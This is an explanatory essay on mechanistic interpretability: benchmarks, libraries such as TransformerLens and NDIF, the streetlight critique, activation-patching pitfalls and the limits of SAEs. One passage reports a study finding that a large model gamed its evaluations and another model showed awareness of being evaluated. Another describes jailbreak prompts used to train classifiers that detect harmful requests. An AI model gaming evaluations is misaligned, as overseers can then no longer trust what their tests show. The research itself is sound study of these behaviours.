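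The best method on average was a refinement of attribution patching that measures the slope at several points between the two prompts instead of one. On the John and Mary task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its average distance from 1 was 0.02. Exact patching scored 0.49, not much better than the 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was too slow to run on as many examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

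The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If a researcher replaces the part of the activation that stores the carried digit with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. MIB counts how often such replacements have the predicted effect. These are two of its results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

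| What the researcher replaces | Position of the right answer | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from labelled examples (DAS) | 76% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% |
| Selected principal components (PCA) | 64% | 63% |
| Selected SAE latents | 54% | 64% |
| The whole activation | 43% | 48% |

"Neurons" here means single entries in the activation vector, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it learns its directions for the variable being tested. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer because Mueller and colleagues selected both with the same procedure. SAE latents generally did no better than neurons. But researchers had already defined every variable in the test, so MIB provides little evidence about whether SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody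 thought to look for.

A competition at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop used MIB to compare new methods on hidden test examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, a combination of four existing methods scored 2.43 on MIB's performance measure, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the refined attribution patching. Readers can compare these numbers directly, which they often can't do when each paper chooses its own test. However, four teams is a small turnout for a benchmark meant to serve the whole field.

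### Does the field already have a paradigm?

Thomas Kuhn's account of science provides another argument for convergence. In his model, researchers who share a paradigm (a set of concepts, methods and standards for good work) can spend their time solving puzzles instead of debating fundamentals. They also discover anomalies that the paradigm can't explain. When enough anomalies accumulate, they cause a crisis, which can lead to a better paradigm.

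In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, though often called "pre-paradigmatic", inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of research on neural networks. The idea that many neurons can jointly represent a concept came from these fields, as did many of the methods. Searching for the text that most activates a neuron resembles Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 experiments on living neurons, and interventions like patching resemble cooling part of a brain to see what stops working.

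Sharkey describes two waves of research within this paradigm. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and focused on neurons, until researchers discovered that many neurons each respond to unrelated things, which caused a crisis. The second turned to sparse dictionaries and entered its own crisis in 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, for example, and larger dictionaries kept splitting concepts into smaller ones.

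If this history is right, converging on SAEs had some value despite the method's serious problems, because many people were working on it and exposed those problems within a few years. The history also suggests that the libraries can't be responsible for the field's most basic assumptions, which are decades older. But Sharkey admits that the question is subjective, and that the field could look pre-paradigmatic when viewed as a branch of machine learning. Sharkey is also developing a rival method, parameter decomposition, so he has a stake in the idea that the second wave is ending.

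*mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more pessimistic about the methods themselves. It points out that techniques like patching fail to explain even a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Agreeing on a method is much less useful if researchers can't answer their question with it.

One commenter on Sharkey's post objects that its history leaves out most research on explainable AI. The commenter argues that mechanistic interpretability largely ignored that work and repeated its mistakes, so the disappointing results from SAEs should have surprised nobody. The commenter doesn't name a specific mistake, but Lamsiyah and colleagues' warning that a model may not rely on its SAE latents closely resembles the older criticism of probes.

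In another case from Sharkey's own history, neuroscientists had observed neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, long before such neurons caused the first crisis in interpretability. Sharkey thinks knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. Shared tutorials may make this kind of oversight more likely, because newcomers can become productive without reading anything from outside the field.

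### What the benchmarks leave out

Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, although its charts show PCA as a baseline and a few tests compare SAEs with neurons or with single entries of the residual stream. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method related to DAS, and it scored 0.87. Chanin later measured 0.71 for a Gemma Scope SAE on SAEBench's version of the test.

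Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several tasks, but they keep those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria. This is reasonable in a test of SAEs. But someone who uses the rankings to pick an SAE may choose the best SAE for a task that a simpler method does better.

MIB is a better guide to choosing a method, and its results give researchers a reason to consider alternatives to SAEs. But it uses patching to score both tracks, so every method has to produce something to patch. One method, information flow routes, finds circuits without interventions. Mueller and colleagues had to adapt it to MIB's definition of a circuit, and it generally did worse than attribution methods. They also found that circuits scored higher if the search had used activations from counterfactual prompts. They expected this because MIB evaluates circuits the same way.

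Neither benchmark tests explanations of how a behaviour developed during training or why a model went wrong halfway through a long answer, so a researcher with a good method for either question would have no leaderboard to enter. The BlackboxNLP competition attracted improvements to familiar methods instead. Arad and colleagues list three teams in the circuit track. Two started from attribution patching scores, and the third developed a more precise way to intervene on paths through the model.

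## Did researchers study what was easiest to study?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to study what is easiest to see instead of what matters most. It is named after a joke about a man who drops his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Since at least 2023, critics have accused interpretability researchers of this, mainly for studying small models and simple tasks. The same criticism could also apply to the questions that MIB and SAEBench leave out. The libraries are partly responsible only if researchers would have chosen differently with better tools.

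### How small the models were

The best data on model choice come from a survey that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran alongside their work on nnsight. They began with the 411 citations in a 2024 review of research on the inner workings of language models. They removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019 and papers without experiments, as well as those that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored under 40%. Random guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options.

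In some ways the survey understates the use of weak models. It counts a paper on both GPT-2 and a much better model as a study of the better one. It also excludes custom models, including the tiny networks that some researchers train only to analyze, such as a transformer that only does modular addition.

The survey may overstate the problem in other ways. Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023, and work on a paper published that spring probably began before its authors could use them. The sample isn't random, since it depends on what one review's writers found relevant. Most BERT-style models have no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models with a similar number of parameters, the learned numbers in a network. And because the review came out in May 2024, the survey doesn't cover what researchers have studied since.

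Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared model sizes. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in interpretability papers. By 2024, the ratio was 10.3. They call this a growing gap, but the ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between, so it did not grow steadily.

The same team runs a service for studying large models, so it benefits if readers see small models as a problem. This matters more for the team's suggestion that engineering barriers were partly to blame than for the counts, which others can check against the published data.

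Memory is the most obvious barrier. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so a model's weights alone need this much space:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | 80 GB graphics processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.23 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

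Hardware costs are a good explanation for why few academics studied the 405-billion-parameter model, but a weaker one for why they chose GPT-2 over an 8-billion-parameter model that fits on a single processor. Still, a student using a free online notebook may not have 16 GB of memory available, and experiments on GPT-2 finish sooner on any machine.

### Why TransformerLens fell behind

Until April 2026, TransformerLens had its own transformer code, and somebody had to fit every new architecture into it. That meant translating the weights and checking that the logits matched the original model's. This design made it easy to reuse patching code across models, but it delayed support for new ones.

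Larson, the current maintainer, calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions. Requests for specific models kept piling up, and any difference from Hugging Face's code could cause bugs.

The maintainers had known for some time that users wanted more models. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over TransformerLens part-time in April 2024 and spoke to about a dozen users. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were among their most common complaints. One suggested remedy, a general wrapper for any Hugging Face model, arrived almost two years later.

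The wrapper, TransformerBridge, is the main change in version 3.0, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026. It runs Hugging Face's original model instead of a rewritten copy. For each architecture, an adapter records which parts of the original code are the attention layers, MLPs and other components, and TransformerBridge attaches uniformly named hook points to those parts. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures.

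Those 9,000 models are not all equally reliable, since the maintainers are still testing the quality of the models' output text, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*. At launch, TransformerBridge lacked the old option for splitting a model across several graphics processors. Larson hoped to have a replacement within three months. In the meantime, the redesign helped people who wanted newer models more than those who wanted very large ones.

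The delay was probably due more to a shortage of labour than to anyone's opinion about which models deserve study. In 2025 Meyer sought donations through Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, asking for $10,000 for two months' work on TransformerBridge and $3,000 for a mentee. A total of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta and Redwood Research.

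Nanda, who had not worked on the library for a while, funded the two months and said he often heard complaints about the problem. Further donations paid for full-time development until the end of 2025. Larson took over in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back. Because so few people did the work, we can infer little from the gaps in the library's coverage about what its users wanted to study.

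Those gaps also can't explain most of the survey result. Contributors added Llama 3 and Mixtral, two much stronger model families, during Meyer's first month. nnsight and pyvene worked with PyTorch models in general. A determined researcher could study a better model, but might have had to give up TransformerLens's tutorials and ready-made scans.

### Renting a place on a larger model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for researchers who lack the hardware to run large models. Funded by the US National Science Foundation, it keeps these models loaded on shared servers, where many people can run experiments on the same copy. A researcher can write an experiment in nnsight, try it on a small model locally, then add `remote=True` to run it on a large one.

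In their tests, NDIF was faster than a researcher's own high-end machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, sending data back and forth took more time than NDIF saved. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the available models include Llama 3.1 405B, and users can request others, including checkpoints from training.

Access to NDIF's servers is free, but only for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can still use nnsight on their own hardware. The servers also block direct access to a model's parameters so that users can't interfere with one another. This restriction suits patching and other experiments on activations, but not studies that need to retrain the model.

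*vLLM-Lens* (2026) presents a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute that is meant for institutions with their own computing clusters. It builds on vLLM, software for running language models quickly. The developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. This took under four and a half minutes on 16 graphics processors.

### Have the models changed?

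Without a newer count, the evidence is patchy. Neuronpedia announced support for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025. vLLM-Lens cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. So some researchers have moved to very large open models, and at least some of what they study there has no equivalent in smaller models.

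Others have stayed with GPT-2. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used TransformerLens to patch all 12 layers of the 117-million-parameter version on thousands of sentence pairs. Hatua wanted to find where the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and expected the middle layers to handle context, such as negation and sarcasm. Most of the effects were instead in the last four layers.

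Hatua studied sarcasm in GPT-2, which is an odd choice because such a weak model may not understand much of it. Hatua chose TransformerLens for its standardised access to activations, which would have been just as useful with a stronger model. In other fields, using a tool where it fits badly is one sign that tools are influencing research. But Hatua could also have picked GPT-2 because so many earlier papers used it.

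GPT-2 is also useful for teaching because experiments on it run quickly and learners can compare their results with published ones. The quick-start example for TransformerLens still loads GPT-2 Small, although the library now supports thousands of other models. A default like this may persist in research simply because people keep using the model they learned on.

*NDIF*, a 2026 abstract about nnsight and its related tools, also attributes the use of small models to limited computing power. The TransformerLens redesign offers a way to test how much the software mattered too. If researchers had been avoiding models because TransformerLens didn't support them, studies of the newly supported ones should have become more common after April 2026, especially among TransformerLens users. If most of those users still choose GPT-2, hardware, teaching and the wish to compare results are better explanations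 than the library's old limits.

### Simple tasks

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) uses the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for a problem with circuit research. It reports that researchers have "deliberately selected" tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have been less successful. This selection makes the method look easier to apply than it is. If a team looks at ten behaviours, can explain only one and publishes that one, readers of the paper can't tell how often the method fails.

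Nanda and Bloom are among the co-authors, so the creators of the main libraries accept at least part of the criticism.

Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that the explanations can be poor even for tasks that researchers chose because they were simple. A circuit may reproduce a model's average performance on a task but do badly on individual examples, which a researcher who reports only the average would miss.

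The phrase is older. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) applies it to the habit of arguing from a few handpicked results on toy models, and credits it to the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. In 2023 Casper argued that people use neural networks for problems they can't solve with an ordinary program, but that circuit researchers were choosing tasks whose solutions a person could easily guess in advance.

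One of Casper's examples was the John and Mary task. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the circuit essentially finds the names, discards any that appear more than once, and answers with the one that is left. But suppose Alice tells Bob that Charlie is having a birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives roller skates to someone. This rule gives "Alice" when the answer should be "Charlie". Casper tried a sentence like this on GPT-2 Small, and the model got it right, so it must have some way of identifying the recipient that the published circuit doesn't explain.

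Casper also complained that researchers rarely explained in their papers how they had chosen a task, so they may have picked whichever one worked. Casper still wanted researchers to explore toy problems, but thought this work took up too much of the field's effort.

Casper's list of examples includes a 2020 study of how an image model detects curves and Anthropic's early work on small transformers, both of which came before TransformerLens. Researchers were therefore choosing neat, simple tasks before the library existed, and some of them had in-house tools. At most, TransformerLens made it easier to keep choosing such tasks.

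The habit has lasted, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is another study of the John and Mary task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* finds that many studies of language models still examine a single next-token prediction, although people usually use these models to write much longer text. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, 21.8% of submissions were described as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. That is a minority, but people who submit to such a workshop probably care more than most about practical use.

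### The defence of simple cases

Biologists have learned a great deal from fruit flies and mice, which they study partly because so many other biologists do. Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability could also benefit from "model organisms", because researchers could check new findings against earlier ones and reuse tools. An ideal model organism would be cheap, open and representative of other models. It would also have public training data, a training process that others can repeat, and several versions that differ only in their random starting point.

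By these standards GPT-2 is convenient but not ideal. OpenAI never released its training text, so researchers can't trace a circuit back to the documents that produced it. Stanford's ten GPT-2-sized models, with their hundreds of saved checkpoints, are better for studying training. TransformerLens loads them just as easily, so ease of loading can't explain a preference for the original GPT-2.

The defence also depends on when a study took place. In 2022, Wang and colleagues presented their work on GPT-2 Small as a step towards larger models and more complex tasks, which they hoped others would study. Most earlier studies had either explained simple behaviour in small models or described complicated behaviour in larger ones only roughly. Starting with a simple case was reasonable then, but another study of the same task four years later is harder to justify unless it tests a new method or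 finds something that applies elsewhere.

Sharkey and colleagues also warn that studying only model organisms could produce claims about neural networks that are true but have little practical value, and could encourage methods that don't work in realistic settings. Read and colleagues' findings show the limits of this approach, since researchers can't use a small model to study a behaviour it doesn't have.

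### Questions that became easy and questions that stayed hard

With TransformerLens, a student can find out in an afternoon where a model computes a one-word answer. Seeing which latents are active on a piece of text takes even less time with Neuronpedia and SAELens. Both questions concern a fully trained model, a short input and activations that the software already stores. Other questions remained hard, but often these tools were not the main reason.

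#### How a mechanism forms during training

Saved checkpoints make it fairly easy to watch a known mechanism appear in a small model. Repeating the 206-run John and Mary scan on 600 checkpoints would take about 124,000 runs. At 0.2 seconds each, that is roughly seven hours, plus the time to load the checkpoints.

The usual patching score does not work early in training. Before the model has learned the task, its clean and corrupted results are almost the same. The score divides by the difference between them, so tiny random changes can produce enormous scores. Researchers need a different measure for the period when the mechanism is starting to form.

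Finding out why a mechanism formed is harder still. The direct test is to change the training data or settings, retrain the model and see whether the mechanism still appears. For anything but a small model, the main obstacle is computing power, so a better patching library wouldn't help much.

Whether this neglect matters depends on the purpose of the research. Sharkey and colleagues think that understanding a finished model may be enough for some goals, but that more ambitious goals may require understanding how its mechanisms change during training.

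#### Which training data caused a behaviour

Researchers call this training data attribution. One method, TracIn, estimates how much a training example z influenced the model's behaviour on a test example z′:

influence(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ is the model's weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate (how large a step training took), and ∇L is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights. The influence is positive if training on z moved the weights in a direction that also reduced the error on z′.

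A full gradient has one number for every parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 16 GB per training example, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take 16 petabytes. Approximations avoid this, but they still require a lot of computing power and access to the training data, which many developers keep private. These are bigger obstacles than TransformerLens's focus on activations.

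Researchers have studied both of these training questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, has about ten pages on how mechanisms develop and nine on training data attribution, compared with about 22 on extracting features, mostly with SAEs and related methods, and 13 on circuits. Page counts are a crude measure and partly reflect the writers' interests, but they suggest that the training questions get less attention than the default ones.

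#### Why a long chain of reasoning went wrong

The compute needed for exact patching grows quickly with text length. Scanning each layer and position of a 10,000-token solution in a 32-layer model would take 320,000 runs, each processing 10,000 tokens instead of the 17 in the John and Mary prompt. In total, the model would process about 900,000 times as many tokens as in Nanda's scan of GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching can avoid most of this computation, though its estimates may be wrong.

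Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to decide what to compare. If a model solves a problem in one attempt and fails in another, the two attempts usually differ in wording and length. The 500th token of one has no natural counterpart in the other, so it is unclear which activation to copy where.

Scoring is a problem too. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same patch can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a patch raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need roughly 400 complete solutions with the patch and another 400 without it to detect the difference reliably. In the John and Mary task, by contrast, one run gives an exact logit difference.

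TransformerLens could hardly have offered ready-made functions for this kind of experiment when researchers had not agreed on a method. The main obstacle is theoretical, and computing power is second.

#### What happens inside an agent

An AI agent acts over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and reading the results. Studying one requires generating a lot of text and recording activations, and software limitations have made this seriously difficult. Before vLLM-Lens, researchers commonly generated the text with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's slower code to record its activations.

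The vLLM-Lens paper timed several tools, including its own, as they generated 1,000 responses with a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer's activations. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as ordinary Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, which implies that TransformerLens took about five and a half times as long as the Hugging Face code. TransformerLens had been as fast as its rivals in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' test of single patches on Llama 3.1 8B.

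That contrast is some of the best evidence that TransformerLens favoured one kind of question. It was competitive when a researcher wanted to patch a short prompt but slow when they wanted long responses. However, the comparison comes from people promoting another tool, who ran it on the cluster they had optimised that tool for. They also expect a new version of nnsight to remove most of their tool's advantage on a single machine.

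Even with better software, researchers still have to work out what to look for when the cause of an agent's mistake may lie dozens of steps earlier, perhaps in a web page it misread. The software also has limits. vLLM-Lens currently works only with the residual stream, which is enough for probes and steering, but someone who wanted to patch individual attention heads in Kimi K2.5 would first have to add the hooks. The developers say coding agents can do this fairly easily.

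## Did shared methods spread shared errors?

People who call interpretability a methodological monoculture mean that most studies rest on the same few methods and so share their blind spots. This can happen, as it did in brain imaging, where nobody noticed a bug in one common package for 15 years. To test this claim for interpretability, we need to know which faults many studies shared, how long they lasted and who found them. We also need to know where each fault lay, because a bug in TransformerLens would affect only its users, while a weakness of patching would also affect people who write their own code. A misleading score can make a method look better or worse than it is.

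### Choices that change a patching result

Researchers who use activation patching have to choose how to corrupt the prompt and how to score the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that both choices can change which parts of a model look important.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing, and swapping the tokens that name the subject for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped tokens the peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched at once. Meng and colleagues' best-known finding, that middle layers recall facts, therefore looks much stronger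 with their own choice of corruption. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

They suspect that noise puts the model into a state it never encountered in training. In the John and Mary task, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, they give that name 58% of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference when the prompt had swapped names, but only about half when it had noise.

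The choice of score matters because some heads make the right answer less likely. After a swap, GPT-2 Small gives the right name a probability of only 3%, so patching in a harmful head can't lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 2.7 points. One of the circuit's two known harmful heads caused a fall of 2.2 points and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

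These problems came from too much variety in methods. Each paper tended to choose its own corruption and score, so a reader couldn't tell whether two papers disagreed about the model or had only set up the experiment differently. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping tokens and scoring the results with the logit difference, as Nanda's TransformerLens demo does. As the library's standard example, the demo probably spread the better practice, but it would have spread a worse one just as easily.

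### Backup components

As Nanda warned, patching can also miss or understate the effect of a component that has a backup. Suppose one head normally adds 2 to the logit difference. When a researcher replaces its activation, a later head that usually adds little responds by adding 1.5 more. The total falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to contribute a quarter of what it normally does.

Wang and colleagues found heads like this in the John and Mary circuit and called them backup name movers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that backups can hide effects in large language models too. The problem comes from how models respond when disturbed, so it would arise with any software. It was also never much of a secret, because the study that made the John and Mary task famous reported it.

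### The subspace illusion

One activation can carry several variables at once, so researchers sometimes patch only a single direction in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which did well in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, learns the direction that best changes the model's answer when patched. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the answer through a path the model does not normally use.

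In a small invented example, a component's activation has two numbers, (a, b). The rest of the model is unaffected by a and would be affected by b, but b is 0 on every normal prompt. The model's score is D = 2b + r, where r comes from other components. The model outputs "Paris" if D is positive and "Rome" if D is negative.

- On the Paris prompt, the activation is (1, 0) and r is 1, so D = 1.
- On the Rome prompt, the activation is (−1, 0) and r is −1, so D = −1.

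The component contributes nothing to either answer. Now a researcher patches the Rome prompt along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

h_patched = h_Rome + [v · (h_Paris − h_Rome)] v

The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto v is √2. Multiplying √2 by v gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The score becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the model outputs "Paris".

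The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses this component to choose which city to name. The patch read the difference between the prompts from a, which doesn't affect the model's output, and wrote some of it into b, which is normally inactive. Patching a alone, b alone, or the whole activation leaves D at −1, and patching the whole activation is an easy way to catch the mistake.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the names in the John and Mary task, one in the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. If the reduction is above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

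| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect vanishes under either check in the MLP but survives both in the residual stream, so DAS can also find directions the model really uses. MLPs are especially prone to the illusion because they compute more numbers internally than they write to the residual stream. This one computes 3,072 and writes only 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger patch after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

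The illusion also weakens Meng and colleagues' argument that their successful edits confirmed where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers that supposedly don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain that this happens because the edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can activate a normally inactive path in almost any MLP in the middle of the model.

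Two months later, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Geiger had helped develop DAS, so the reply was partly a defence of their own method. But Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point about their simplest example, where a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction the genuine one. In a real transformer, that change would mix the activations of different components, so the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is easier to defend there.

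TransformerLens's ready-made scans replace whole activations, so researchers who used them mostly avoided this fault. SAE researchers are more exposed to it because editing a latent changes the activation along a single direction. This is one reason Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a model may not rely on a latent even if the latent is useful for controlling it.

### Detecting harmful requests

The most damaging result for SAEs came from a team that had helped popularise them, the Google DeepMind group behind Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs could detect that a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that SAEs should already be useful for something if they would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception.

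The researchers wanted a classifier that would keep working on unfamiliar prompts. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier that can use only a few latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

For training, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply, such as a role-play scenario. They also made some harmful requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. This gave 4,046 training examples.

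The hard test had 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless prompts that look toxic. It used two jailbreaks that were not in the classifiers' training data and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

Every classifier used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The score was the probability that the classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the hard test. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe could fit the training data and handle new prompts of the same kind, but contrary to the team's prediction, it did distinctly worse on the hard test.

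Part of the problem was that Gemma Scope's published SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On the hard test it scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning, so the SAEs had lost some of the information the task needed.

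The team decided to deprioritize basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs. The probing result alone would not have been enough to prompt this decision, but other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared probes on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely performed best, and did so mainly when the labels were very unreliable.

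SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. While checking which latents best separated the two training sets, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers corrected this and other differences in format before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probes, so the comparison slightly understated the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without SAEs, by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe.

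### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had used SAE latents to remove a known bias from a classifier, thought the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce a classifier that copes better with unfamiliar prompts. In this view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. Marks would have preferred a test in which a person reads the latents and chooses which ones the classifier may use.

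A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about harmful intent, so if a probe can find it and SAEs can't, that still counts against SAEs. The team member would have accepted slightly worse performance, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. The team member also agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses.

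Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers can already label the target. They think an SAE is more worthwhile when researchers want to discover concepts or reuse the same latents for many questions.

This defence is reasonable, but the advantage in discovery also needs testing against simpler methods. The question-mark latent was a real discovery, but a simpler method would probably have found it too. Deleting gendered words from the text worked well in Marks's own example, where the goal was to keep gender out of guesses about professions. Marks accepted that this made the original success less impressive, but still thought SAEs could help where no such shortcut exists.

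### Scores that don't measure understanding

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE shouldn't reveal any learned concepts. Yet in many settings these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on automated interpretability, which is also one of SAEBench's metrics.

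A likely reason is that even a random network passes along information about the words it receives. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about that word. A high average score is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, though the result doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare their results with a random model's.

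Smith and colleagues found that the same kind of score has another flaw because researchers usually average it equally over all latents. In a hypothetical SAE with 16,000 latents, 15,000 each respond to one specific pair of words, and the other 1,000 do all the reconstruction of activations in a way nobody can interpret. If the simple latents score 100% and the rest score zero, the average is 94%. But the 1,000 uninterpretable latents are active almost all the time, so weighting each latent by how often it activates would bring the score close to zero.

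### Faults in labels or in latents?

Bad scoring can also make SAEs look worse than they are. *AxBench* (January 2025) reported that simple methods were better than SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the labels given to SAE features were partly to blame. When the features were labelled with a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia's labels, SAEs did about as well as LoRA, one of the benchmark's main baselines. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on.

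Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe the text that activates a latent, but a latent that responds to a topic won't necessarily make the model talk about it. Because so many people use the same website, many of them could have made the same mistake of judging a latent's effect by its label. Correcting this mistake still doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to steer a model, since in *AxBench* no method that changes a model's internals steered better than putting the request in the prompt.

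CLaS-Bench, the language-control study, raises a similar doubt. The simple method takes the average activation on text in the chosen language, subtracts the average on other text, and adds the difference to the residual stream. It scored 84.5 on a measure that combines whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant. The same idea applied to SAE latents scored 42.3.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against blaming the whole gap on SAEs. The simple method did best at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and part of the gap may come from the shortage of published SAEs for other layers. This caveat matters less to someone who only wants a working tool today and has to use existing SAEs.

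### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Circuit research also has an evaluation problem because most circuit scores, including the faithfulness score in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, depend on replacing the signals outside the circuit with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts.

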